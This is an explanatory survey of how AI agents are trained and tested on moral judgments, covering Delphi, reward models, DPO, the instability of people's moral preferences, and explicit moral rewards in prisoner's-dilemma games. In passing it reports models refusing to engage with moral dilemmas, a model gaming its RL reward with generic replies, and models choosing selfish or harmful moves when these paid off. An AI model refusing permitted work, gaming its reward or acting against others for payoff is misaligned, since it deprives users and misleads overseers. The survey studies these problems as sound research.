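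The learned values of U contained errors that testing on pairs can easily miss. One model gave "My cup is half full" a value of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a value of −1.7. It also rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The models were also poor at telling controversial cases from clear ones. The best scored 69% on a measure where random guessing scores 50%.

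### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi to answer moral questions in ordinary language. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines 1.7 million judgments about morals and manners from existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. Delphi started from a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about everyday life, because moral judgments depend on such knowledge. For example, judging whether a child should touch an electric socket requires knowing about electricity.

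Delphi could adjust its answers to small changes in a situation. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, it matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. A public demonstration received more than four million queries, and critics of the project objected to automating moral judgment at all.

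The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4. Only Delphi had trained on the Norm Bank, so its higher score does not show that it had a better grasp of morality. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training data. Delphi probably learned, in part, how these particular crowdworkers, mainly educated white Americans, labelled things.

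Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias with about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced this to 0.2%, which suggests that Delphi sometimes described the world when the researchers wanted a moral judgment. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive. It also misjudged unusual combinations that people would judge easily, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

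The researchers collected questions that Delphi got wrong in the public demonstration, paid people to judge them, and trained a new version on the answers. The new version rejected 0.7% of the statements about rights. The researchers also built a hybrid system that breaks a situation into parts, applies ten written moral principles alongside Delphi's judgments, and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions.

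### How newer models do

General-purpose language models can now answer such questions without special training. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models agree more closely with human preferences in Moral Machine dilemmas. The distance from human preferences follows a power law in model size, so each tenfold increase in size reduces it by about the same proportion.

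This kind of agreement does not extend to every dilemma. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, most models gave different answers from the majority of people.

Current models can be difficult to test. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports that models at first often refused to engage with Moral Machine dilemmas because of their safety training. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether five models, including GPT-5.2, rank values transitively, meaning that a model that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience also puts honesty above obedience. The test requires the probability of each possible next word, so the researchers had to leave out Anthropic's Claude and run the other models without their reasoning modes. The models might answer differently with reasoning switched on, which is how people often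 use them.

High scores on the older tests are also hard to interpret. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. Sixty-six used fixed test cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Fifty-two compared the model's verdict with a reference answer, and by the survey's count only one required the model to find the morally relevant details in raw information. A housing agent would have to do that constantly, because the morally relevant facts in a case file aren't labeled. Snoswell and colleagues add that current models understand moral concepts far better than they act on them.

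### From comparisons to a language model's behaviour

Comparisons can also change how a language model replies. The reward model r(x, y) that guides such training usually learns to predict people's choices between replies with the Bradley–Terry formula. With the penalty λ for drifting from the starting model π₀, the ideal result of the training is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

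where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a user asks who should get a kidney. Before training, the model recommends patient A 20% of the time and a random draw 80% of the time. If 75% of raters prefer the reply recommending patient A, its reward is higher by ln 3, or 1.10. With λ = 1, training triples the odds of that reply from 1:4 to 3:4, which gives it a probability of 43%. With λ = 0.5, the odds rise ninefold and the probability is 69%. With λ = 0.1, the model recommends patient A more than 99.9% of the time. The raters' answers are the same in all three cases, so a technical setting determines how often the model gives the reply that a quarter of them preferred.

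*Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above to express the reward in terms of the language model itself:

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂:

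σ( λ log[ π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ] − λ log[ π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ] )

Developers adjust π until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. In the kidney example with λ = 1, tripling the odds of the first reply implies a reward difference of ln 3, as before. The method removes a stage of training but still assumes that one score per reply can explain people's comparisons.

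Training a language model with a reward model that ranks moral answers well does not always teach it to give good answers. Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a small model, Flan-T5-XL, on ETHICS. Training on labelled examples raised its accuracy from 55% to 79% on virtue ethics and from 52% to 63% on commonsense morality, but did not help on deontology. When the researchers then applied reinforcement learning, using rewards based on another AI system's judgments, accuracy fell back to 56% on virtue ethics and 52% on commonsense morality. The reward models had given low scores even to well-reasoned answers, and the researchers suspect the language model got higher rewards by returning to generic replies. The models were small, so the result is a warning about the method but not evidence about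 the leading systems of 2026.

### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, already trained on vast amounts of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked whether reward models retain values from that text. They studied ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they recorded the score each reward model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

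A reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons. Across 27 positive prompts, the Llama group ranked words about individual achievement higher and the Gemma group ranked words about relationships higher, a medium-sized difference. On average, the Gemma group's top ten answers included five relationship words and no achievement words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama group. The pattern reversed on another 27 prompts, which asked for things like "the worst thing ever", as expected if the scores reflect values and not just how common the words are.

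To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues examined the underlying language models. The same pattern appeared in their word probabilities, even before developers had trained them to follow instructions. The researchers also used the idea behind direct preference optimisation to calculate the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. This reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

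The ICLR 2026 paper also reports controlled experiments, in which the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models, using identical data and settings for each. They repeated this with different sources and amounts of data, and the difference was repeatable and "surprisingly durable".

A likely reason is that comparisons between replies leave many questions open. If no rater ever has to choose between freedom and love, many reward models fit the answers equally well, and the base model determines which one training finds. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem with partial identifiability. One-word answers to abstract questions do not show how large the effect would be in a decision about housing or kidneys. But even a developer who collects moral comparisons carefully could get a reward model with different values by choosing a different base model.

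## Whether moral answers are stable, shared and worth following

The case for training an agent on people's moral judgments rests on three premises:

1. People's answers express settled preferences.
2. There is a sound way to combine different people's preferences into one ranking.
3. An agent ought to act on that ranking.

Most surveys put each question to a person only once, so they cannot show whether the same person would answer differently a week later.

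### Asking the same question for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of fictional patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. The researchers expected three of these six to be easy and three to divide people. They shuffled the order of the patients and their traits to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

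A person's *response stability* on a pair is the percentage of times they made their more common choice between the two patients. It ranges from 50%, an even split, to 100%, when they never changed their answer. Stability averaged more than 99% on the easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the divisive ones. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair. The number of traits that differed between patients mattered little, since one easy pair differed in all five and answers to it were still 99% stable. The changes were most clearly linked to the difficulty of the choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated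 how much priority each person gave to each patient, and answers on the divisive pairs were less stable when the two priorities were close (a rank correlation of 0.54).

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even for someone whose preferences never change. If one patient's score is always 7.3 times the other's, the person picks that patient 88% of the time. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a changed preference. Changed answers are still a practical problem, because a designer needs answers to close cases to learn how many years of waiting a person would trade for a year of life, and those are the cases on which people waver. The choice also matters to the patients, even when the person choosing is indifferent.

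Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person's sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This small difference may understate how consistent people are with themselves, because each session model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people each learned from all of one person's sessions. When a fixed rule generated the answers, the session models still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The nine-point gap between that figure and 79.6% could come from changing priorities or from ordinary wavering.

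### Noise or a change of mind

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed 6% to 20% of their answers, and they changed more on harder pairs. Models of one person's sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

Some participants relied on fewer traits as the sessions went on, perhaps because they grew tired or worked out what mattered to them. Others kept using many traits but repeatedly changed the weight they gave each one. They may have answered partly at random or considered each case afresh.

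If people are forming a considered view, a designer should give their latest answers the most weight, and if they are getting tired, the least. If they lapse at random, a training method that tolerates noise is enough. A designer cannot tell which is happening from choices alone, just as it was impossible to distinguish selfishness from temptation that way in the coin example.

Interviews provide some of the missing evidence. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney cases. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgments, some of whom said more information might change them. Ten used rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express, such as counting a trait only beyond some threshold. People who revise a view while explaining it may well be learning,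 but an interviewer's questions can also sway them.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. In the study of 404 people, models trained on individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict a random answer. But for the least stable group, errors tended to grow with time since training. A constant rate of random answers would not cause this growth, though increasing fatigue might. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, gave their models a measure of each person's stability as an extra input. This changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and sometimes lowered it.

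Two weeks is too short to observe most changes in moral outlook. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the usual methods fix the training signal when people give their answers. A deployed model therefore keeps acting on those earlier preferences while its users and the world change.

### Two populations behind one majority

If 75% of answers favour patient A over patient B, each person might choose A three times out of four, or three-quarters of people might always choose A while the rest always choose B. In both cases, a survey that asks each person once gives the same result, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A three times B's score.

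Asking everyone the same question twice would show whether they all lean the same way or fall into two fixed groups. If each person has a 75% chance of giving the more common answer, their two answers will match 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. If there are two fixed groups, each person's answers will always match.

One of the divisive pairs in the study by Boerstler and colleagues falls between these extremes. Patient A had waited seven years and was of normal weight. Patient B had waited three years and was obese, but would gain ten years of life to A's five, could work longer hours and had two elderly dependents. Patient A received 71.9% of the choices, and stability averaged 87.9%. If everyone had leaned towards A equally strongly, stability would have been about 72%. The figures would fit a population in which 79% of people lean towards A, 21% lean towards B, and everyone chooses the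 patient they lean towards 88% of the time. People changing their own answers and lasting disagreement between people would then contribute about equally to the spread of answers.

The difference matters once an agent acts on the result. If everyone leans towards A, an agent that always picks A does what each person would usually do. If a fixed quarter of people prefer B, the agent overrules those same people every time.

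Freedman's version of the kidney exchange draws weights from the range of people's views instead of using one averaged score, which gives such a minority some influence. With averaged scores, the exchange almost always found a kidney for young, healthy patients who rarely drank. With drawn weights, their advantage was smaller, and the exchange matched about as many patients overall. However, two identical patients can fare differently because the computer drew different weights. Prejudiced views also have some influence, and Freedman suggests exploring ways for medical experts to correct the outcomes.

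A language model could also reproduce the spread of human answers instead of the most common one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) suggests training for this, because models fine-tuned on human choices still did not give undecided answers in the right cases. But if a model recommends option A 75% of the time, that could reflect either doubt that people share or a minority who prefer another option.

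### Adding up preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets out a well-known argument for combining preferences by adding them up, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the agent too, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and that they all share the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the agent prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

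U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, on the grounds that someone who did not know which person they would become should consider each equally likely. Equal weights still require a common scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and choices between two patients do not provide one.

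Training a reward model on many people's comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*, rather than to this sum. In a Borda count, an option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Take the earlier cycle of kidney preferences (35% ranked the patients A, B, C; 40% C, A, B; 25% B, C, A). For every 100 voters, A earns 110 points, C earns 105 and B earns 85. Patient A comes first, although 65 of the 100 voters prefer C to A. C would have won if the designer had left B out of the survey, but the final scores do not show that the result depended on that choice.

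### Giving weight to moral theories

People who disagree about a case may be applying different moral theories. An agent can assign each theory a *credence*, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and choose the action with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*:

Σₜ c(t) × t(a)

where c(t) is the credence in theory t, and t(a) is the score that the theory gives to action a. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, treat the credence as the share of people who favour the theory, and argue that it should be adjusted to the situation.

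In their example, a firefighting robot enters a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save only one of two rooms. The left holds insulin that many people will need if the blockade lasts, and the right holds an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by total well-being, gives saving the left room a score of 1 and saving the right room a score of 0. A duty-based theory gives them 0 and 3. The credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the duty-based theory.

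The robot lacks the time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian score for the left room is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil rate its reliability at 0.1. Under one of their rules, this lower number replaces the credence of 0.6 for that room, and the two credences are then rescaled to 0.2 and 0.8. The left room's expected choiceworthiness is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The right room keeps the original credences and gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient.

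Even without the adjustment, the right room would score higher, with 1.2 to the left room's 0.6. The duty theory's score of 3 decides the case, and Szabo and Modgil leave aside how to put different theories on one scale. If the duty theory gave the right room only 1, that room would score 0.4, and the adjustment would change the outcome by lowering the left room's score from 0.6 to 0.2.

The adjustment can also make the robot reject an action that every theory ranks highest. In a second version of the example, utilitarianism again scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while a theory that combines rules with calculation scores them 4 and 3, so both theories rank the left room higher. But only the combined theory's score for the right room is reliable, so the credence given to that theory when scoring the right room rises from 0.4 to 0.87. The robot then chooses the right room, because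 its weighted score is 2.61 and the left room's is 2.2.

Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a form of Simpson's paradox. For example, women can have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, if they apply more often to selective departments. But the analogy does not remove the difficulty, because the reversal depends on where a theory sets its zero, which may be arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from both of the combined theory's scores leaves 1 and 0. The theory still prefers the left room by the same margin, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0. With ordinary credences, such a shift never changes the decision.

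The proposal does address a weakness of surveys, which often leave out details that would change a reasonable person's answer. People might say that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save three pedestrians, but think differently if, on a real road, there were a third option that risked only injuries. Similarly, someone who bans vehicles from a park may not have thought of ambulances.

### From "preferred" to "right"

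Even stable and unanimous preferences can be poor guides. Nichols reports that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, think it wrong to steal from one another but acceptable to take from outsiders. A survey of the Mbuti alone would find agreement, but outsiders would have good reason to object to an agent that acted on that view.

Even if most people would choose patient A to receive a kidney, concluding that A should get it also requires a moral premise, such as that public opinion should decide who receives scarce organs. No number of kidney comparisons can establish that premise.

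*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) made this objection to Delphi, the model trained to answer everyday moral questions. Delphi's developers said it models descriptive ethics, meaning what people think is moral. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral verdict on a new situation is a prescription, whatever the developers intended. They add that some of Delphi's verdicts are not moral at all, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you have a soy allergy, which is sound health advice.

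Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because it has no single answer that anyone can check by measurement. When most people share a prejudice, as with hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe, the average reflects it. Moral views have improved through debate and dissent, as with the abolition of slavery, but people have no way to argue with a model trained on present judgments. It also becomes unclear who is responsible for the model's verdicts, because the crowdworkers who supplied the judgments have no control over what the model derives from them.

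This objection has some internal tension, because if morality has no correct answer, it is unclear in what sense a prejudiced majority is mistaken. Talat and colleagues could reply that moral views get their authority from open debate, which averaging bypasses.

They would prefer machines that are safe without making moral judgments, as seat belts are, and that leave decisions to the people they assist. This would suit many products, but a housing agent has to rank one family above another, and any rule for doing so takes a moral position. Leaving the final decision to a caseworker would at least make someone answerable for it. Keswani and colleagues found similar views when they interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

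### Other targets for an agent

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives further reasons not to treat preferences as the target, even when an agent serves only one person. People adapt their preferences to their circumstances, including oppressive ones, so satisfying those preferences may prolong the harm. An agent that optimises for someone's current preferences may also manipulate that person. And expected utility theory, which reward learning relies on, describes how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable.

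An agent could instead aim at *informed preferences*, meaning what a person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This would suit participants whose views on kidney patients became clearer with practice. It helps less when a person's values themselves change, such as when they adopt a new way of life, because the later preferences are not necessarily better informed than the earlier ones. The agent would also have to predict conclusions the person has not yet reached, and those predictions would be hard to check.

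*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes standards that fit the agent's role. It argues that existing training already works this way to some extent, because when developers ask people which reply is more helpful or less harmful, people judge the replies against a standard rather than saying what they want for themselves. On this view, a good general assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants and does not pretend that every hard choice has a best answer. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them and may refuse to harm others.

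A standard for a housing agent might require it to ignore applicants' ethnicity and explain every refusal, whatever a survey found. Public preferences could then settle questions the standard leaves open, such as how much an extra year of waiting should count. But people also disagree about what a role requires, and some roles are unjust.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the people affected should negotiate the standards an AI system follows. A fair procedure need not count every preference equally. For example, most users might enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably ask for a veto. If most raters are insensitive to a kind of demeaning remark, giving every rater equal weight trains the model to allow it. A fair procedure can give the losing side a reason to accept the result, but it cannot guarantee that the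 result is right, and someone still has to decide who takes part.

### Writing the principles down

Developers can also put the standards in a document, as in Constitutional AI, where a model criticises and revises its own replies and is trained on the revisions. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic sets some firm rules and explains its reasons for the conduct it wants. Anyone who disagrees can point to the passage they object to, which they can't do with an average of many judgments like those used to train Delphi.

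Written principles still depend on learned judgment. A model told to "treat applicants fairly" must still decide whether a lottery is fairer than a queue, and it relies on what it learned in training, which may include the prejudices the principle was meant to exclude. In 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* doubted that models could learn to reason reliably by criticising themselves, and recommended formal theories of moral reasoning as a check. Models have improved greatly since then, but better reasoning would not settle who should write the principles. A company can invite the public to help draft them, as some versions of the method do, or it can write them alone and publish them.

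## Training agents in social dilemmas with explicit moral rewards

Designers can turn a moral principle into a formula and train an agent to maximise its value, instead of leaving a model to interpret the principle in writing. *Social dilemmas* are convenient for testing such explicit moral rewards. In these games, everyone does better if all the players cooperate than if none do, but each player gains by leaving cooperation to the others.

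The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model on a repeated version with these points, the agent's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

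Defecting always earns the agent one point more than cooperating (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0) and lowers the partner's score by three. If both players defect for the extra point, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating.

### Four rewards for one game

The selfish reward is the agent's own points. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The rule-based (deontological) reward expresses the rule "do not defect against a partner who has just cooperated": breaking it costs 3, and everything else earns 0. The combined reward is the agent's own points minus the same penalty. If the partner cooperated in the previous round, the rewards are:

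| Agent's move | Partner's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Rule-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

If the partner defected in the previous round, the penalty does not apply, so the rule-based reward is 0 for every outcome and the combined reward equals the selfish reward.

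A utilitarian agent should therefore always cooperate, which adds 2 to its reward whatever the partner does. A rule-based agent should cooperate with someone who has just cooperated, but has no reason to prefer either move after a defection. For the combined agent, cooperating is better than defecting by 2 after the partner cooperates and worse by 1 after the partner defects, so it should copy the partner's last move, a strategy called *tit-for-tat*.

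These comparisons cover only the next round. A selfish agent that looked further ahead might cooperate too, if its partner plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating earns 3 in every round, while constant defection earns 4 once and 1 from then on, so cooperating is better whenever the discount factor γ is above 1/3.

### Training a small language model

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, because they expected many working agents to run on models small enough for a personal device. The prompt contained the table of points and both players' last moves. To discourage the model from reproducing pretraining text about the prisoner's dilemma, they left out the game's name and called the moves "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect). The prompt asked which action would achieve the highest possible score, even when the training reward was moral, so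 a model could earn a moral reward only by learning to disregard part of the question.

Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, starting from random previous moves. In one set-up, it played five rounds per episode against a fixed tit-for-tat program, and then the PPO algorithm adjusted the model. In the other, two language models learned against each other, three rounds at a time. A model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two labels. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and left out occasional runs in which the model never learned to give a valid answer.

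Against tit-for-tat, the selfish agent learned to defect, even though defecting for five rounds against a partner who starts by cooperating earns 8 points and cooperating earns 15. This suggests that training reinforced each move for its immediate reward, as is usual in fine-tuning language models.

The moral agents mostly behaved as the table of rewards predicts. The utilitarian agent reached mutual cooperation. The combined agent cooperated and defected about equally often, but learned not to defect against a cooperator. The rule-based agent obeyed its rule nearly 100% of the time. It also came to cooperate after defections, although its reward was the same either way. When two models learned together, the selfish and rule-based agents behaved much as before, while the utilitarian and combined agents defected slightly more.

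The researchers also trained agents on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. These agents partly unlearned their selfish strategy. They cooperated less than agents trained on moral rewards throughout, but they had only half as many episodes with a moral reward, and in later tests the two groups played fairly similarly.

"Unlearning" here means that the model's priorities change, though it may still be able to play selfishly. In their earlier survey of hybrid methods, Tennant and colleagues mention a suggestion that fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unchanged model. If 500 episodes can make a selfish agent more cooperative, anyone with access to the model could presumably train it to be more selfish again.

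### Four other games

An agent that has learned to care about total welfare should cooperate only where cooperation raises it. To see whether the trained agents did this, Tennant and colleagues had them play four more games against a partner that moved at random:

- **Stag Hunt:** two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a hare alone.
- **Chicken:** each player wants the other to give way, and both lose if neither does.
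- **Bach or Stravinsky:** two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different ones.
- **Defective Coordination:** the players want to make the same choice, and both do best if they both "defect".

The table gives the two players' total points for each combination of moves.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
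| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The utilitarian agent cooperated almost every time in all five games. In Defective Coordination, this lowers the total payoff that its reward is meant to maximise. If the partner cooperates half the time, constant cooperation produces an average total of 1, while constant defection would produce 4. In the other four games, always cooperating with such a partner does at least as well as always defecting, so only Defective Coordination clearly distinguishes an agent that maximises welfare from one that just cooperates. The agent could not have learned this difference from the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation always raises the total.

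The researchers scored the agents by *moral regret*, the gap between the highest moral reward a game offered and the reward the agent received. By the utilitarian measure, all the trained agents did worse in the three coordination games than in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of this regret was unavoidable. In Bach or Stravinsky, a partner who chooses at random will pick a different concert from the agent half the time, whatever the agent does.

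The rule-based agent had very little regret by its own standard. It almost never defected against a cooperator in any game, and it usually defected after a defection. But following the rule doesn't always lead to good outcomes. In Defective Coordination, the rule forbids defecting against a cooperator, which is the first step from the outcome worth 2 towards the one worth 8.

### Changing the labels and the wording

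The agents had learned to attach meaning to the action labels. When the researchers swapped the labels so that "action2" meant cooperate, the selfish agent kept choosing "action2" and looked very moral, while the agents trained on moral rewards looked worse. The points table in the prompt showed the new meanings, but the agents did not adjust.

The researchers used new labels, "action3" and "action4", when testing the agents in other games, to rule out simple memorisation. However, cooperation was still the lower-numbered action and still came in the first row of the table. Reordering only the rows or only the columns made little difference, but reversing both made the selfish agents appear more cooperative than the moral ones. The utilitarian agent's cooperation in every game may therefore have been partly a habit of choosing the first option. The rule-based agent must have learned something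 more, since its choice depended on the partner's last move.

The agents played much the same way when sentences replaced the game's table of points. Their answers were closer to random when the choice was between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean it alone, with no points mentioned. Even then, the moral agents leaned towards cooperation and the selfish agent towards defection, as their training would suggest.

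The researchers also tested whether instructions alone would work by telling the untrained model to follow each moral value. The model failed to give valid answers, so this comparison could not show what training adds. The researchers used one small model and one training game in their experiments, and left the question of which games produce wider effects to later work.

### Exploitation by selfish partners

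The method began with much simpler agents. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) used programs that store the estimated value of each move in a table. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, learning as they played, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector earned 4 and the partner 1.

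Besides the utilitarian and rule-based rewards, the researchers tried a *kindness* reward for every act of cooperation, and an *equality* reward:

1 − |x − y| / (x + y)

where x and y are the two players' points. A fifth reward mixed kindness with equality.

By the end of training, the utilitarian, rule-based, kind and mixed agents never defected. They did very well with one another, but a selfish agent defected against them every time. For the utilitarian agent, continuing to cooperate is still the best policy under its reward, which counts both players' points equally. Cooperating with a defector produces a total of 1 + 4 = 5 points, while defecting in return would produce only 2 + 2 = 4.

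The equality agent defended itself against the selfish one by always defecting. Its reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 when one player exploits the other and 1 when both make the same move, so it has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs, although they slowly moved towards cooperation when the researchers trained them for longer.

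The later combined reward avoids this problem by making defection the better move against a defector. But it also makes the agent's own points part of its goal, which may be undesirable in an agent that acts for other people.

### The designers' rule and people's preferences

The main objection to this work, and to any explicit moral reward, is that the designers supplied the moral content. For example, if most people would forgive a first defection, the agent has no way to learn this.

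Choosing the size of the penalty involves a moral judgment. In the game above, any penalty over 1 is enough to make the combined agent cooperate with a cooperator. If defecting gained 5 points instead of 1, a penalty of 3 would no longer deter it. The designer who sets the penalty is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether the rule should give way when the stakes rise.

Defenders can reply that the formula can be inspected, like a written constitution, and that it is cheap because it needs no human raters. A rule can also be practical outside games. The rule-based reward requires only a record of the partner's last action, while the utilitarian reward requires everyone's payoffs, or at least a reliable estimate of them.

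An explicit moral reward is transparent, but designers still have to test what the agent learned from it. Nobody could have predicted from the utilitarian formula that the trained agent would cooperate in Defective Coordination, or that swapping two labels would change its choices.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi accept that hand-written rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users, so their 2025 position paper, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, proposes adding learned reward models. For example, the rule-based reward does not specify how the agent should treat a partner who has just defected. A reward model trained on a user's own comparisons could determine whether the agent forgives or retaliates.

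Adding the two rewards would not guarantee that the agent follows the written rule. If the learned reward favours exploiting a cooperator by 2 points, the penalty of 3 still outweighs it, but if it favours exploitation by 4, the agent breaks the rule. A designer who wants the rule to hold for every user must limit the size of the learned reward or forbid the action outright.

Another way to use human data is to take the form of the reward from theory and estimate its weights from human choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* uses a formula from behavioural economics called *homo moralis*. An agent with these preferences gives weight 1 − κ to its own payoff and weight κ to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. With the points used above, cooperating is worth 3κ − 1 more than defecting, so an agent with κ above 1/3 cooperates. The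 researchers computed the best choices for selfish and moral agents in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate them. They fixed the preferences in advance, but a designer could estimate κ from how people play.

### Models without moral training in these games

Special training would be unnecessary if ordinary language models already cooperated when selfish play would earn them more. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, built a test of this called MoralSim. They gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma and the *public goods game*, in which players pay into a shared fund that grows and is then divided equally. Suppose two players have 10 units each and the fund grows by half. If both pay in everything, each ends up with 15. If only one pays, that player ends up with 7.5 and the other with 17.5.

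Each game had a neutral version and three story versions in which cooperation was the moral choice. In one story, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival companies could make cleaning products safely or pollute. In the third, rival AI companies could respect their users' privacy or violate it. If only one company violated privacy, it won 75% of the new users. If both did, a scandal reduced new users to 60, which the companies split equally.

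The prompts set no explicit goal, though the stories put the model in charge of a business. The partner was a program that either always cooperated or always defected, so the model could never gain later by behaving well. The morality score is the percentage of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average share of its money it contributed.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
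|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
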